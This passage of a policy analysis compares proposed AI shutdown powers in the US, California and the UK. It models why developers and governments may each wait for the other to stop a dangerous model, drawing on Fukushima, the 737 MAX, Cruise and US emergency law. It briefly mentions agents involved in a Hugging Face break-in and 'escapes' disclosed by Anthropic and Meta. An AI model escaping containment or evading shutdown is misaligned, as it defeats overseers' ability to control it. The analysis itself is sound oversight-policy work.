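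Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reported that California's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. People wrongly attribute a similar condition to H.R. 9917. The developer would decide first, and the state could overrule it if it made the wrong decision.

Requiring a refusal before the state can act could cause trouble in practice. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI let its tests continue in June and restarted them in July because its staff misjudged the danger, not because they defied an official. The state would have had to learn of the problem and ask OpenAI to stop before it could act. A refusal can also be hard to establish. Anthropic and the White House still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 in June. A law could avoid such disputes by treating a missed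 deadline as a refusal. It would also need to cover a developer that is willing to shut a model down but can't.

Two other recommendations would make the shutdown power more useful. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, so officials would be more likely to hear of it while they could still act. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. California's proposed independent testing would cover training and development as well as public use, so inspectors could examine a model that the company didn't plan to sell.

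The recommendations have no legal force yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent AI audits, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session of the legislature or using his existing powers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had doubted the legal basis of the Fable 5 order, praised the recommendations for their detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns.

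### The British amendments

The British proposal is aimed at data centres. Alex Sobel's amendment NC12 would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State shut down a data centre or an AI system that it runs. The amendment would create no power by itself, because ministers would still have to write the regulations. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) requires the regulations to make data-centre operators:

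- install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown;
- maintain secure channels for receiving orders;
- hold regular emergency exercises;
- report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before they resume operations.

NC12 handles restarting better than H.R. 9917 because an operator would know what kind of work it had to do, although the amendment leaves it to regulations to settle who decides whether that work is good enough. The exercises would also reveal a broken shutdown system before an emergency.

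The Secretary of State would have to report an order and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days, possibly sooner than Congress would hear of one, and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Failure to comply with the requirements on data centres would be a crime. The regulations could let officials who suspected this offence close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation, which H.R. 9917 does not offer. NC12 provides this route only against such enforcement, so an operator challenging the original order would probably have to use the ordinary procedure for reviewing ministers' decisions.

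Shutting down a data centre may cut off many customers who have nothing to do with the incident, so a minister should switch off the AI system alone wherever possible. The power to shut down data centres would also do little about a model that runs on servers abroad, and a developer could move its work to another country.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported NC12 but that the government had not endorsed it. By late August, the bill it would amend had reached the House of Lords, where members have proposed bringing more data centres and AI services under the bill's ordinary security rules. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron wants the communications regulator to be able to include a data centre of any size if an incident there could seriously affect the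 economy or daily life. Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones also want to establish whether the rules on digital services cover generative AI. Lord Tarassenko would give Britain's AI Security Institute a role in guiding companies whose services rely on AI. These amendments are about preventing and managing security risks, and would not give a minister the power to shut down AI systems.

| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | What must happen first | How the company could challenge it | Status |
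|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | In a House committee |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | In court, after the shutdown | No legal force; bills possible from 7 December |
| UK amendment NC12 | Secretary of State | A security compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | High Court, at least against forcible enforcement | Not considered by the Commons as of 3 June; wider bill now in the Lords |

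### Who should have the final say

ControlAI, a campaign group that supports both H.R. 9917 and NC12, wants governments to have the authority to order shutdowns. Its US executive director, Connor Leahy, told Axios that every sport separates the referee from the players, and that regulation should never come from industry. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot stop a threat to national security on its own soil. Officials usually know much less about a model than its engineers do, and may choose the wrong measure. Leahy would give the government authority despite its current capabilities. He has a point about conflicts of interest, because a developer will always have a financial stake in the decision, while a government can hire the experts it lacks. His argument is weaker once an incident has begun, because there is no time to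 hire them.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, would give neither developers nor governments full control. She wants a technically capable government agency that engages deeply with what companies are building and how they test it, along with outside audits and legal liability. The small size of the EU's model-testing unit suggests that such an agency could take years to build. But Toner's plan would reduce how much officials have to learn during an emergency, because it includes regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. She thinks checks just before a release are easier to rush because companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly. Regular assessments would also cover unreleased models, which H.R. 9917 may miss.

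Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, want the government to have statutory power to block or reverse deployments. In Amodei's plan, using that power would depend on the findings of outside assessors. H.R. 9917 gives outside assessors no role in an order, and the Secretary consults only two other members of the same administration. Sceptics may suspect a large developer of favouring audits that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Congress could address this concern by exempting small companies, as H.R. 9917 already does through its revenue threshold.

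The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about the government's power than the companies'. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argued that the government's ability to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. The ruling that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic supports this concern. H.R. 9917 could add to the danger because it defines loss of control so broadly that an official who disliked a chatbot's political answers might try to present them as an incident.

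Rejecting the bill would not protect companies from this, however, because the government would keep its current powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took Fable 5 offline without having to identify an incident listed in a statute or choose a proportionate measure. A law with tighter limits, including a ban on orders based on the lawful content of a model's answers, would better address the concern about speech.

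*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 clearly identifies who decides, but it is unclear whether an order can cover internal models and how serious a loss of control must be to justify one. Bureau of AI raises a similar problem with California's term "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger", because the published summaries do not specify what evidence would be enough. The argument for broad terms is that legislators cannot foresee every danger, so a precise list may leave out the next one. A law could apply a broad standard to an order lasting a few days and require specific evidence to extend it.

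Some opponents think a mandatory switch would itself be dangerous (Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, 2026). An attacker who took over a shutdown system could, for example, turn off a model that power companies rely on. But developers can already switch off the models they host, and H.R. 9917 would leave them operating the controls. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compared shutdown systems to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. He expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers from those who can't.

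Defenders of voluntary cooperation see less need for new powers. An article in the Washington Examiner said that no regulator 30 years ago foresaw what people would do with the internet, and argued that more confrontational rules would have been disastrous. It opposed a licensing system and favored the government's existing arrangements with developers, who have shown they are willing to cooperate. The cryptography findings support this view, since Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about them before the public, but OpenAI was slow to notify Australia of the Medicare breach. Voluntary arrangements also give officials no way to compel a developer that refuses to stop a model. The comparison with the internet is a stronger argument against licensing than against a shutdown power, which would apply only in an emergency and leave companies free to release new models.

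## Why each side may wait for the other

If lawmakers give governments the power to order shutdowns, both the developer and a government will be able to stop a dangerous model. Each may prefer the other to act, because whoever stops the model pays for the shutdown and takes the blame if the alarm was false.

### What makes each side hesitate

A developer has four main reasons to wait:

- It loses revenue while the model is offline.
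- Its rivals keep running their models and can take its customers.
- Stopping can look like an admission of fault, which may help people who later sue.
- If the government orders the stop, the company can share the blame for it. Commercial contracts also often excuse a supplier that stops because of a government order, but rarely one that stops by choice.

Fear of blame affected Japan's nuclear industry in similar ways. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) reviewed what the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had learned from the 2011 accident at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. An earlier inquiry had concluded that utilities could follow the government's standards and then say "it's not our fault". Some TEPCO staff wanted the company to accept that the disaster was partly man-made, but other departments objected that this would betray former executives, who were likely to face lawsuits.

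A government has different reasons to wait:

- It usually knows less than the developer about the model, and much of what it does know comes from the developer.
- A needless shutdown harms users at once, and they will blame the officials who ordered it. If the officials wait and the model does harm, people may blame the company first.
- The developer or its customers may sue, as a customer of Anthropic did over the Fable 5 order.
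- Officials may believe that the developer's engineers know best, and take their inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The developer may draw the same conclusion from the officials' silence.

### How sure a developer must be before it stops

A developer may wait too long even if no government is involved, because much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose stopping a model costs $10 million and prevents $200 million of harm if the danger is real. Someone who would bear all the harm should stop the model when the chance that the danger is real is above 5%, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million. A developer might expect to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. It would then compare the $10 million with a possible loss of $20 million, and wait until the chance was above 50%.

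At a 30% chance, the expected harm is $60 million, six times the $10 million cost of stopping. The developer's expected share of the harm is $6 million, so it keeps the model running. Making it liable for half of the harm would lower its threshold for stopping to a 10% chance.

These figures leave out the costs to users. If a shutdown would also cost users $30 million, the right threshold for society as a whole would rise from 5% to 20%. If it would cost them more than $90 million, a developer that ignored those costs would stop the model too readily.

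### The volunteer's dilemma

The developer has a further reason to wait if a government can also stop the model. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed situations where one volunteer can protect a whole group, but each member would rather leave the job to someone else. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses. Diekmann (1993) extended the analysis to players who give up unequal amounts by volunteering and have unequal interests in the outcome, which fits a developer and a government better.

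In a simple version, each side pays a cost, c, if it stops the model and suffers a loss, D, if nobody does. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do. The numbers here are invented, and could represent money, blame or a mixture of the two:

| | Government stops the model | Government waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops the model | Developer loses 30, government loses 20 | Developer loses 30, government loses 0 |
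| Developer waits | Developer loses 0, government loses 20 | Developer loses 100, government loses 50 |

Neither side has a choice that is best whatever the other does. A side that expects the other to act should wait, and a side that expects the other to wait should act. If neither can predict the other, each may act only some of the time. A mixed equilibrium is a pair of probabilities at which neither side could do better by changing its own. Writing F for the firm that developed the model and G for the government, the calculation is:

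1. If the developer acts, it loses c_F, which is 30.
2. If it waits, it loses D_F, which is 100, but only when the government also fails to act.
3. These two choices cost the developer the same on average when the government fails to act with probability c_F/D_F, or 30/100 = 0.3.
4. By the same reasoning, the government's two choices cost it the same when the developer fails to act with probability c_G/D_G, or 20/50 = 0.4.
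5. Nobody acts with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12% of the time.

If only the developer could stop the model, it would always do so, because a loss of 30 is smaller than a loss of 100. Adding a government that could also act therefore creates a 12% chance of disaster. There is also a 42% chance that both act, in which case one of them takes a loss unnecessarily. On average, each side loses as much as it would by always acting.

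In this equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on the other's costs. If a new law halved the government's cost of acting to 10, the developer would fail to act only 20% of the time, and the chance that nobody acted would fall to 6%. The government would act no more often than before, but the developer would act more often because it could rely on the government less. This is hard to believe of real officials, who would surely act more readily if their costs fell.

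Adding more players can raise the chance that nobody stops the model. If N identical players could each stop it, each would fail to act with probability (c/D)^(1/(N−1)). With c/D at 0.3, the chance that nobody acts is 9% for two players, 16% for three and 26% for ten. In an AI incident, the players might include several agencies and the cloud companies that host the model.

### How a rule can settle who acts

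In the game's two other equilibria, either the developer or the government always stops the model and the other never does. Neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. But as Diekmann points out, players usually cannot reach such an outcome without coordination.

A clear rule can provide that coordination. If the law requires the developer to stop the model, and both sides expect it to comply, the developer knows that nobody else will stop it. The developer then acts, even if the law carries no penalty, because it loses 30 by acting and 100 if nobody does. A law could instead give the job to the government. In the example the loss would then be smaller, 20 instead of 30, but the game leaves out speed and knowledge, which usually favour the developer.

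Many people would want the government as a backstop in case the developer fails to act. California's recommendations would let the state step in when a company refuses to contain its system. But a developer that is certain the state will act after a deadline can save itself 30 by waiting for the deadline to pass, which brings back the original problem. To prevent this, the rules have to make being overruled cost the developer more than stopping the model on its own, for example through a fine for missing the deadline.

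### What the game leaves out

A developer loses revenue whether it or the government stops the model, as Anthropic did when Fable 5 went offline, but the game sets the developer's loss at zero when the government acts. If lost revenue makes up 25 of the developer's loss of 30, and the apparent admission of fault makes up the other 5, waiting for an order saves it only 5. In the new mixed equilibrium, the government fails to act about 7% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts falls from 12% to below 3%. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to wait only when an order would spare it a lot of blame or legal trouble.

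Both sides must also know there is a decision to make. Australian officials had not heard of the Medicare breach, so they were not waiting for OpenAI to act on it.

Each side in the game also chooses only once, whereas in a real incident it can watch the other and act later. In *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie (1994) studied a version in which players decide how long to wait for someone else to volunteer. This is closer to an AI incident, where someone may eventually stop the model but the harm grows in the meantime.

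Finally, people may coordinate better than the mixed equilibrium suggests. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argued in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that differences between players can help. If everyone can see that one player is best placed to act, the group may not need a formal rule. A developer that hosts its own model is often that player.

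### Seawater at Fukushima, 2011

The clearest example of a company waiting for a government comes from the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, the plant needed water to cool its Unit 1 reactor, and fresh water was running out. The alternative was seawater, which could leave the reactor unusable. The costly safety measure in an AI incident is usually to stop a model, whereas at Fukushima it was to start using seawater, but the incentives are similar.

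TEPCO's *The Time-line Regarding Seawater Injection to Unit 1* (2011) records that fresh water stopped flowing at about 2.53 pm on 12 March. An explosion delayed the switch to seawater, which workers began pumping at about 7.04 pm. At about 7.25 pm, TEPCO's representative at the prime minister's office reported that the prime minister, Naoto Kan, had not yet approved the use of seawater. After a discussion with the plant, headquarters decided to suspend the pumping.

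Kan had not ordered a halt. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Tetsuro Fukuyama* (2011), he and other officials had been discussing whether seawater might restart a nuclear chain reaction. The head of the Nuclear Safety Commission had told them that "the possibility is not zero", so they asked the nuclear regulator to report by 8 pm. They thought TEPCO needed at least an hour to prepare, and did not know that it had already started injecting seawater. Headquarters was waiting for approval from the government, which thought the decision was still to be made and was waiting for advice.

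The economy minister told TEPCO at about 8.05 pm to start pumping, so headquarters waited about 40 minutes. Meanwhile, the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, kept the water flowing. The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) reported that he told workers to ignore the stop order he was about to give them. In May, TEPCO announced that pumping had stopped for almost an hour, then corrected itself five days later, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco now says reactor seawater injection wasn't halted* (2011).

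TEPCO later said that headquarters had worried about damaging its future cooperation with the government and had expected the suspension to be short. NAIIC, the commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate the accident, blamed a mindset of "obedience to authority" and found that TEPCO had tried to guess what the government wanted. It also criticised the prime minister's office for intervening in matters that the company could handle, because this made it easier for TEPCO to give up responsibility.

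The wait happened even though the rule was clear. Fukuyama said the law allowed TEPCO to make the decision itself, and TEPCO (2011) says the economy minister had already ordered the use of seawater at about 6.05 pm, two hours earlier than in Fukuyama's account. Headquarters still gave more weight to the prime minister's doubts. A developer could react in the same way to a hesitant phone call from the White House, regardless of who had the legal authority to decide.

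TEPCO had waited much longer before the accident. According to Okuyama, a contractor calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The company's engineers wanted to plan defences, but their managers instead asked an engineering society for more research, which one group manager saw as "buying time". The tsunami came 31 months later. The threshold example explains this delay better than the volunteer's dilemma, because the managers doubted that such a wave was likely enough to justify the expense.

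### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

A nearly new Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down.

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond to the kind of fault involved, while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a repair, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years, an average of one every two years, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA expected the repair by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of them between the first crash and the second.

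The FAA's estimate may have been too low because it assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, a delay that could have destroyed a real aircraft. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. In the FAA's defence, its estimate was for an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and airlines had fewer than 400 by March 2019. By the FAA's figures, the risk in the first few months was much lower than one crash every two years.

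Two days after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA said it had found "no basis" for grounding the aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019). It grounded them the next day, 13 March. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cites new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data, which suggested that the two crashes might have the same cause. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) quotes the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, as saying "we would not take action until we had data".

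Business Jet Traveler reported that Boeing also recommended a grounding on 13 March, although it said it still had "full confidence" in the aircraft. Boeing could therefore support the decision without admitting that the design was at fault.

The law allowed the FAA to ground the 737 MAX immediately by emergency order. Its order let aircraft already in the air land but not take off again. A grounding would not have caused much disruption in the United States. The Los Angeles Times reported that American Airlines used the model for 85 of its 6,700 daily departures.

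This case fits the volunteer's dilemma less well than Fukushima does. The FAA depended on Boeing for test results and the repair, but the two had agreed on a plan and both thought the remaining risk was acceptable. Their main mistake was setting the threshold for a grounding too high and then requiring firm evidence that the two crashes were connected. An AI regulator that insisted on knowing the cause of an incident before acting could make the same mistake.

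### Cruise's robotaxis, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. They tried to show the officials the full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, though more than 100 employees already knew about it, according to a later investigation for Cruise by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The investigators also found that Cruise's leaders had concentrated on correcting reports that their car had caused the accident.

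The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed this. On 26 October the company stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country.

The DMV waited partly because it lacked information that Cruise had from the start. Cruise still kept its cars on the road until a regulator acted. It may simply have hoped to avoid a stop altogether, since its rival Waymo was running robotaxis in the same city. No evidence shows that it wanted an order so that the regulator would share the blame. The delay probably hurt Cruise more than a short pause would have, because the DMV's suspension had no end date and the dispute over the video damaged trust in the company. General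 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

| Case | Who waited for whom | How long | What broke the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | TEPCO's headquarters waited for the prime minister, whose office was waiting for safety advice | About 40 minutes, though pumping continued | The plant's manager ignored the suspension, and a minister then gave the order to pump |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA waited for Boeing's repair, then for evidence linking the crashes | 135 days after the first crash, three after the second | The second crash and the evidence from it |
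| Cruise | The DMV waited for full information from Cruise, which kept operating until the DMV acted | 22 days until the DMV's order, 24 until the national halt | Another agency told the DMV about the dragging |

### Companies and governments that did not wait

Companies sometimes stop without an order. OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update within days, although no government had asked it to. Piechowicz notes that Ethiopian Airlines and several other airlines grounded their own 737 MAX aircraft. Cruise went further than the California DMV's order required by also halting outside the state.

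These companies were under strong pressure to act. OpenAI's users were complaining, Ethiopian Airlines had just lost an aircraft and everyone on board, and Cruise had already lost its most important market.

Governments can also act early. The US government ordered Fable 5 offline about a day after Amazon's warning. Miller and Gillies reported in *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes* that Canada and some 40 other countries barred the 737 MAX before the United States did. Canada acted on satellite data that showed possible but unproven similarities between the crashes. In August 2023, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine. Within a day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

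The foreign groundings suggest that a government acts sooner when it has less to lose by acting. Boeing is an American company, and the FAA had approved its aircraft, so a grounding also cast doubt on the FAA's own work. Most of the other countries had much less to lose. The threshold example predicts this pattern, but the mixed equilibrium does not, because there what a side stands to lose by acting has no effect on how often it acts.

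The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the idea. Fukushima shows that a company can wait for a government even when the law lets it act alone. In the other two cases, missing information and a high threshold explain most of the delay. The same seems true of the Hugging Face break-in, since nothing made public so far suggests that OpenAI's staff were hoping for an order when they let their tests continue. Developers may become more likely to wait as governments gain clearer powers, because they will have more reason to expect an order.

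### Coordinated pausing

A rule about who acts first does nothing about a developer's fear that its rivals will keep running. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which developers would stop together:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its work, such as training or deploying that model.
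3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when their models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme would make stopping less expensive for the developer. In the threshold example, suppose that $6 million of the developer's $10 million cost comes from customers who would move to rivals. If the rivals paused too, stopping would cost the developer only $4 million, and its threshold would fall from 50% to 20%. That is still well above the 5% that would be right for someone who bore all the harm. Coordination cannot close the rest of the gap, because the developer would still bear only a tenth of the harm, so liability or a legal duty to stop would be needed.

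*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a version of the volunteer's dilemma in which the cost of volunteering falls as more players volunteer. If that cost is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to produce a volunteer, while in the ordinary game it is less likely to. But one volunteer is still enough in this model, whereas a coordinated pause works only if most of the leading developers join it.

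Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily, under public pressure. They could sign an agreement to pause under set conditions. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause when any of their models failed its tests. Or a law could require developers to run the tests and pause if a model failed. A voluntary scheme would be the quickest to start, but each developer would face the same temptation to let the others pause while it carried on.

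Competition law is an obstacle to private agreements to pause, because regulators may treat rivals who agree to hold back products as a cartel, even if their purpose is safety. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but say that developers would have to solve this problem first. A law requiring the pause would largely avoid it.

The scheme could also discourage thorough testing. A developer that found a dangerous capability would have to halt its own work, and might have to tell rivals enough for them to recognise the same danger in their own models. It could avoid both by testing less. A shared auditor would reduce this temptation, because the developer would no longer decide how thorough the tests are.

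Coordinated pausing is better suited to dangers that developers find in planned tests than to sudden incidents. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to stop its own agents within hours, and a pause by Anthropic or Google would not have helped. A pause could have helped in the following weeks, when Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes of their own and every developer had reason to check its tests before continuing.

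## How nuclear, oil-spill and food-safety law divide the same decision

A clear rule about who acts first can keep a company and a government from waiting for each other. US law has such rules for nuclear plants, oil spills and contaminated food, where, as with AI, a company's mistake can hurt many people outside it. A nuclear operator keeps control of its reactor while public authorities protect the people nearby. After an oil spill, the company responsible works under a federal official who can take charge. The food regulator must give a company the chance to recall contaminated food voluntarily before it can order a recall.

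### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Each plant has a written list of emergency action levels, such as a high radiation reading or a loss of cooling, and reaching one puts the plant in one of four emergency classes. The State of Arizona's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2024) describes the lowest class, an "unusual event", as a minor problem that requires no action from the public. In the third class, small amounts of radioactive material could escape near the plant, and sirens sound if people need to protect themselves.

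An emergency goes through these steps:

1. Instruments show that the plant has passed an emergency action level.
2. The operator has 15 minutes to assess the signs, classify the emergency and declare it.
3. The operator has another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities.
4. It tells the NRC immediately afterwards, and no later than an hour after the declaration.
5. If people outside the plant may be in danger, the operator recommends protective measures, such as staying indoors or evacuating.
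6. State and local authorities decide what to tell the public to do.

Both 15-minute limits come from an appendix to the NRC's reactor rules, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, which last checked the text in August 2026. The one-hour limit is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. In all but the lowest emergency class, the operator must also connect the NRC to a live feed of plant data within that hour. NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2015) covers the operator's recommendations, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* confirms that state and local authorities make the final decision about protecting the public.

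The first 15 minutes start when the signs of an emergency are available to the operators, even if the operators have not yet understood them. Under most AI reporting laws, the reporting period starts later, when the developer discovers an incident or reasonably believes one has happened. The NRC also forbids operators to use the 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the fault and avoid declaring an emergency.

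Automatic systems shut the reactor down when readings pass set limits, and the operators can shut it down by hand. Declaring an emergency does not in itself trigger a shutdown. In an emergency, a licensed senior operator can approve a departure from the plant's licence if the public needs immediate protection, so the control room doesn't have to wait for executives or the NRC. The NRC can order a shutdown, but the company's staff still run the plant.

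For many ordinary shutdowns, the operator needs no special permission to restart the reactor. If the reactor has exceeded a "safety limit", one of the most important limits in its licence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must authorise the restart. The operator pays for repairs and lost output. Its insurance, backed by a pool that all reactor owners pay into, covers harm to the public. The insurance can also cover the costs of a precautionary evacuation, even if no radiation escapes, as long as an authorised official reasonably thought the evacuation necessary.

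Some of these details may change because the NRC is rewriting its regulations. A presidential order of May 2025 gave the agency 18 months to finish, according to its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported on a 553-page proposal in July.

### Oil spills

Each large oil spill has a federal on-scene coordinator, usually a Coast Guard officer if the spill is at sea. Under the regulations, the coordinator is to encourage the company responsible to respond, where practicable. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the coordinator may monitor the company's work, direct it, or arrange for someone else to remove the oil at any time. If the spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, which includes wildlife and beaches, the coordinator must direct the whole response.

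This shift of authority depends on judgement and has no fixed deadline. Under the version published by J. J. Keller, a compliance firm, the coordinator is to consider the spill's size and character and the nature of the threat, and to consult others on matters outside the coordinator's expertise. Authority can shift even if the company hasn't refused or failed to act. If the company does nothing about a substantial threat, the Code of Federal Regulations (2007) requires the government to start the response as well as direct it.

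The company responsible normally pays for the cleanup, but a federal fund can cover the work in the meantime and reimburse states for reasonable costs. Federal law usually caps the company's liability for damages. The company can lose that cap if it refuses reasonable cooperation or disobeys an order without good cause, so waiting for the government to do the work can be expensive. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Response to substantial threats to public health or welfare* (2011) lets the coordinator decide when the removal is complete, after consulting the governors of the affected states.

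### The Deepwater Horizon well test

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and left BP's Macondo well pouring oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The government had the legal authority to direct the response but lacked the expertise. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that the offshore regulator had at most five employees overseeing BP's work in Houston. One of them missed more than half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior officials asked two of the regulator's employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

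From early on, BP needed government approval for its procedures around the well, but officials mostly checked whether the work was safe and followed the regulations, not whether it was likely to succeed. After an attempt to plug the well with heavy mud failed in late May, government scientists began to challenge BP's assumptions and make it plan for the worst case. On 8 July, 79 days after the explosion, Admiral Thad Allen, the national incident commander, told BP that it would need his approval for each key decision.

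By 12 July BP had fitted a new cap that could close the well completely. But if the blowout had damaged the well, closing it could force oil sideways into the rock and up through the sea floor, where containing it would be almost impossible. BP and the government therefore planned a test in which they would close the cap and watch the pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). They agreed in advance what each result would mean:

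| Pressure after closing | Interpretation | Length of test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | Major damage is likely | Reopen the well within 6 hours |
| 6,000 to 7,500 psi | Uncertain | Up to 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 psi | A leak is unlikely | Up to 48 hours |

About two hours before the test was due to start on 13 July, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen postponed the test for a day while outside experts examined the risks, and a leak in the cap then took another day to repair.

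BP closed the well at 2.25 pm on 15 July. The pressure was just over 6,600 psi, in the uncertain range. Within hours, the government's science advisers concluded that oil was leaking into the rock and that the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen the well. BP heard this and called the offshore regulator's regional director, who agreed with the company that the well should stay closed overnight. Another admiral, Kevin Cook, then reminded officials that they had already agreed to allow 24 hours for a reading in this range, and they accepted his argument.

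Overnight, government scientist Paul Hsieh built a new model of the oil reservoir, using a colleague's phone photograph of the pressure readings. The model showed that the pressure could be this low without a significant leak. The next morning the government kept the well closed and decided to review that choice every six hours.

From 17 July, Allen extended the test 24 hours at a time. PBS's *Oil Cap Test to Continue for Additional 24 Hours* quotes him as saying that the government and BP had agreed to the extension, but his letters to BP were orders. After monitoring found a seep on the seabed, he wrote on 18 July that BP must investigate any seeps and report within four hours (National Incident Commander, 2010). He also demanded a written procedure for reopening the well quickly. The seep turned out to be natural, and BP never had to reopen the well.

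The advance agreement stopped officials from reversing a good decision because of one worrying reading. They were also lucky, because their thresholds relied on incomplete knowledge of the reservoir. If the advisers had been right about the leak, the same agreement would have kept a damaged well closed all night.

Short extensions also have a weakness, because a renewal can come late. CBS News' *Trial of Gulf Oil Well Cap Extended for 24 Hours* reported that Allen made his decision less than two hours after the original 48 hours ended. His letter of 18 July mentions an earlier extension on the 16th, so the permission may not have lapsed. But any law that relies on renewals needs to specify what happens when one is late.

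### Food recalls

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to rely on voluntary recalls for most foods until 2011. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, it can now start the mandatory recall process if it finds a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or lacks an allergen warning, and that eating it would cause serious illness or death. It must then give the company a chance to stop selling the food and recall it. If the company refuses or doesn't act in time, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately. The company can have an informal hearing within two days of that order. The FDA can order a recall only after offering the hearing, and only its Commissioner can make that decision.

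The FDA first used the full procedure against Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company that sold powdered kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects. Two samples collected by Oregon officials and four collected by the FDA contained salmonella. The company refused to show investigators its records. The case then moved quickly:

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
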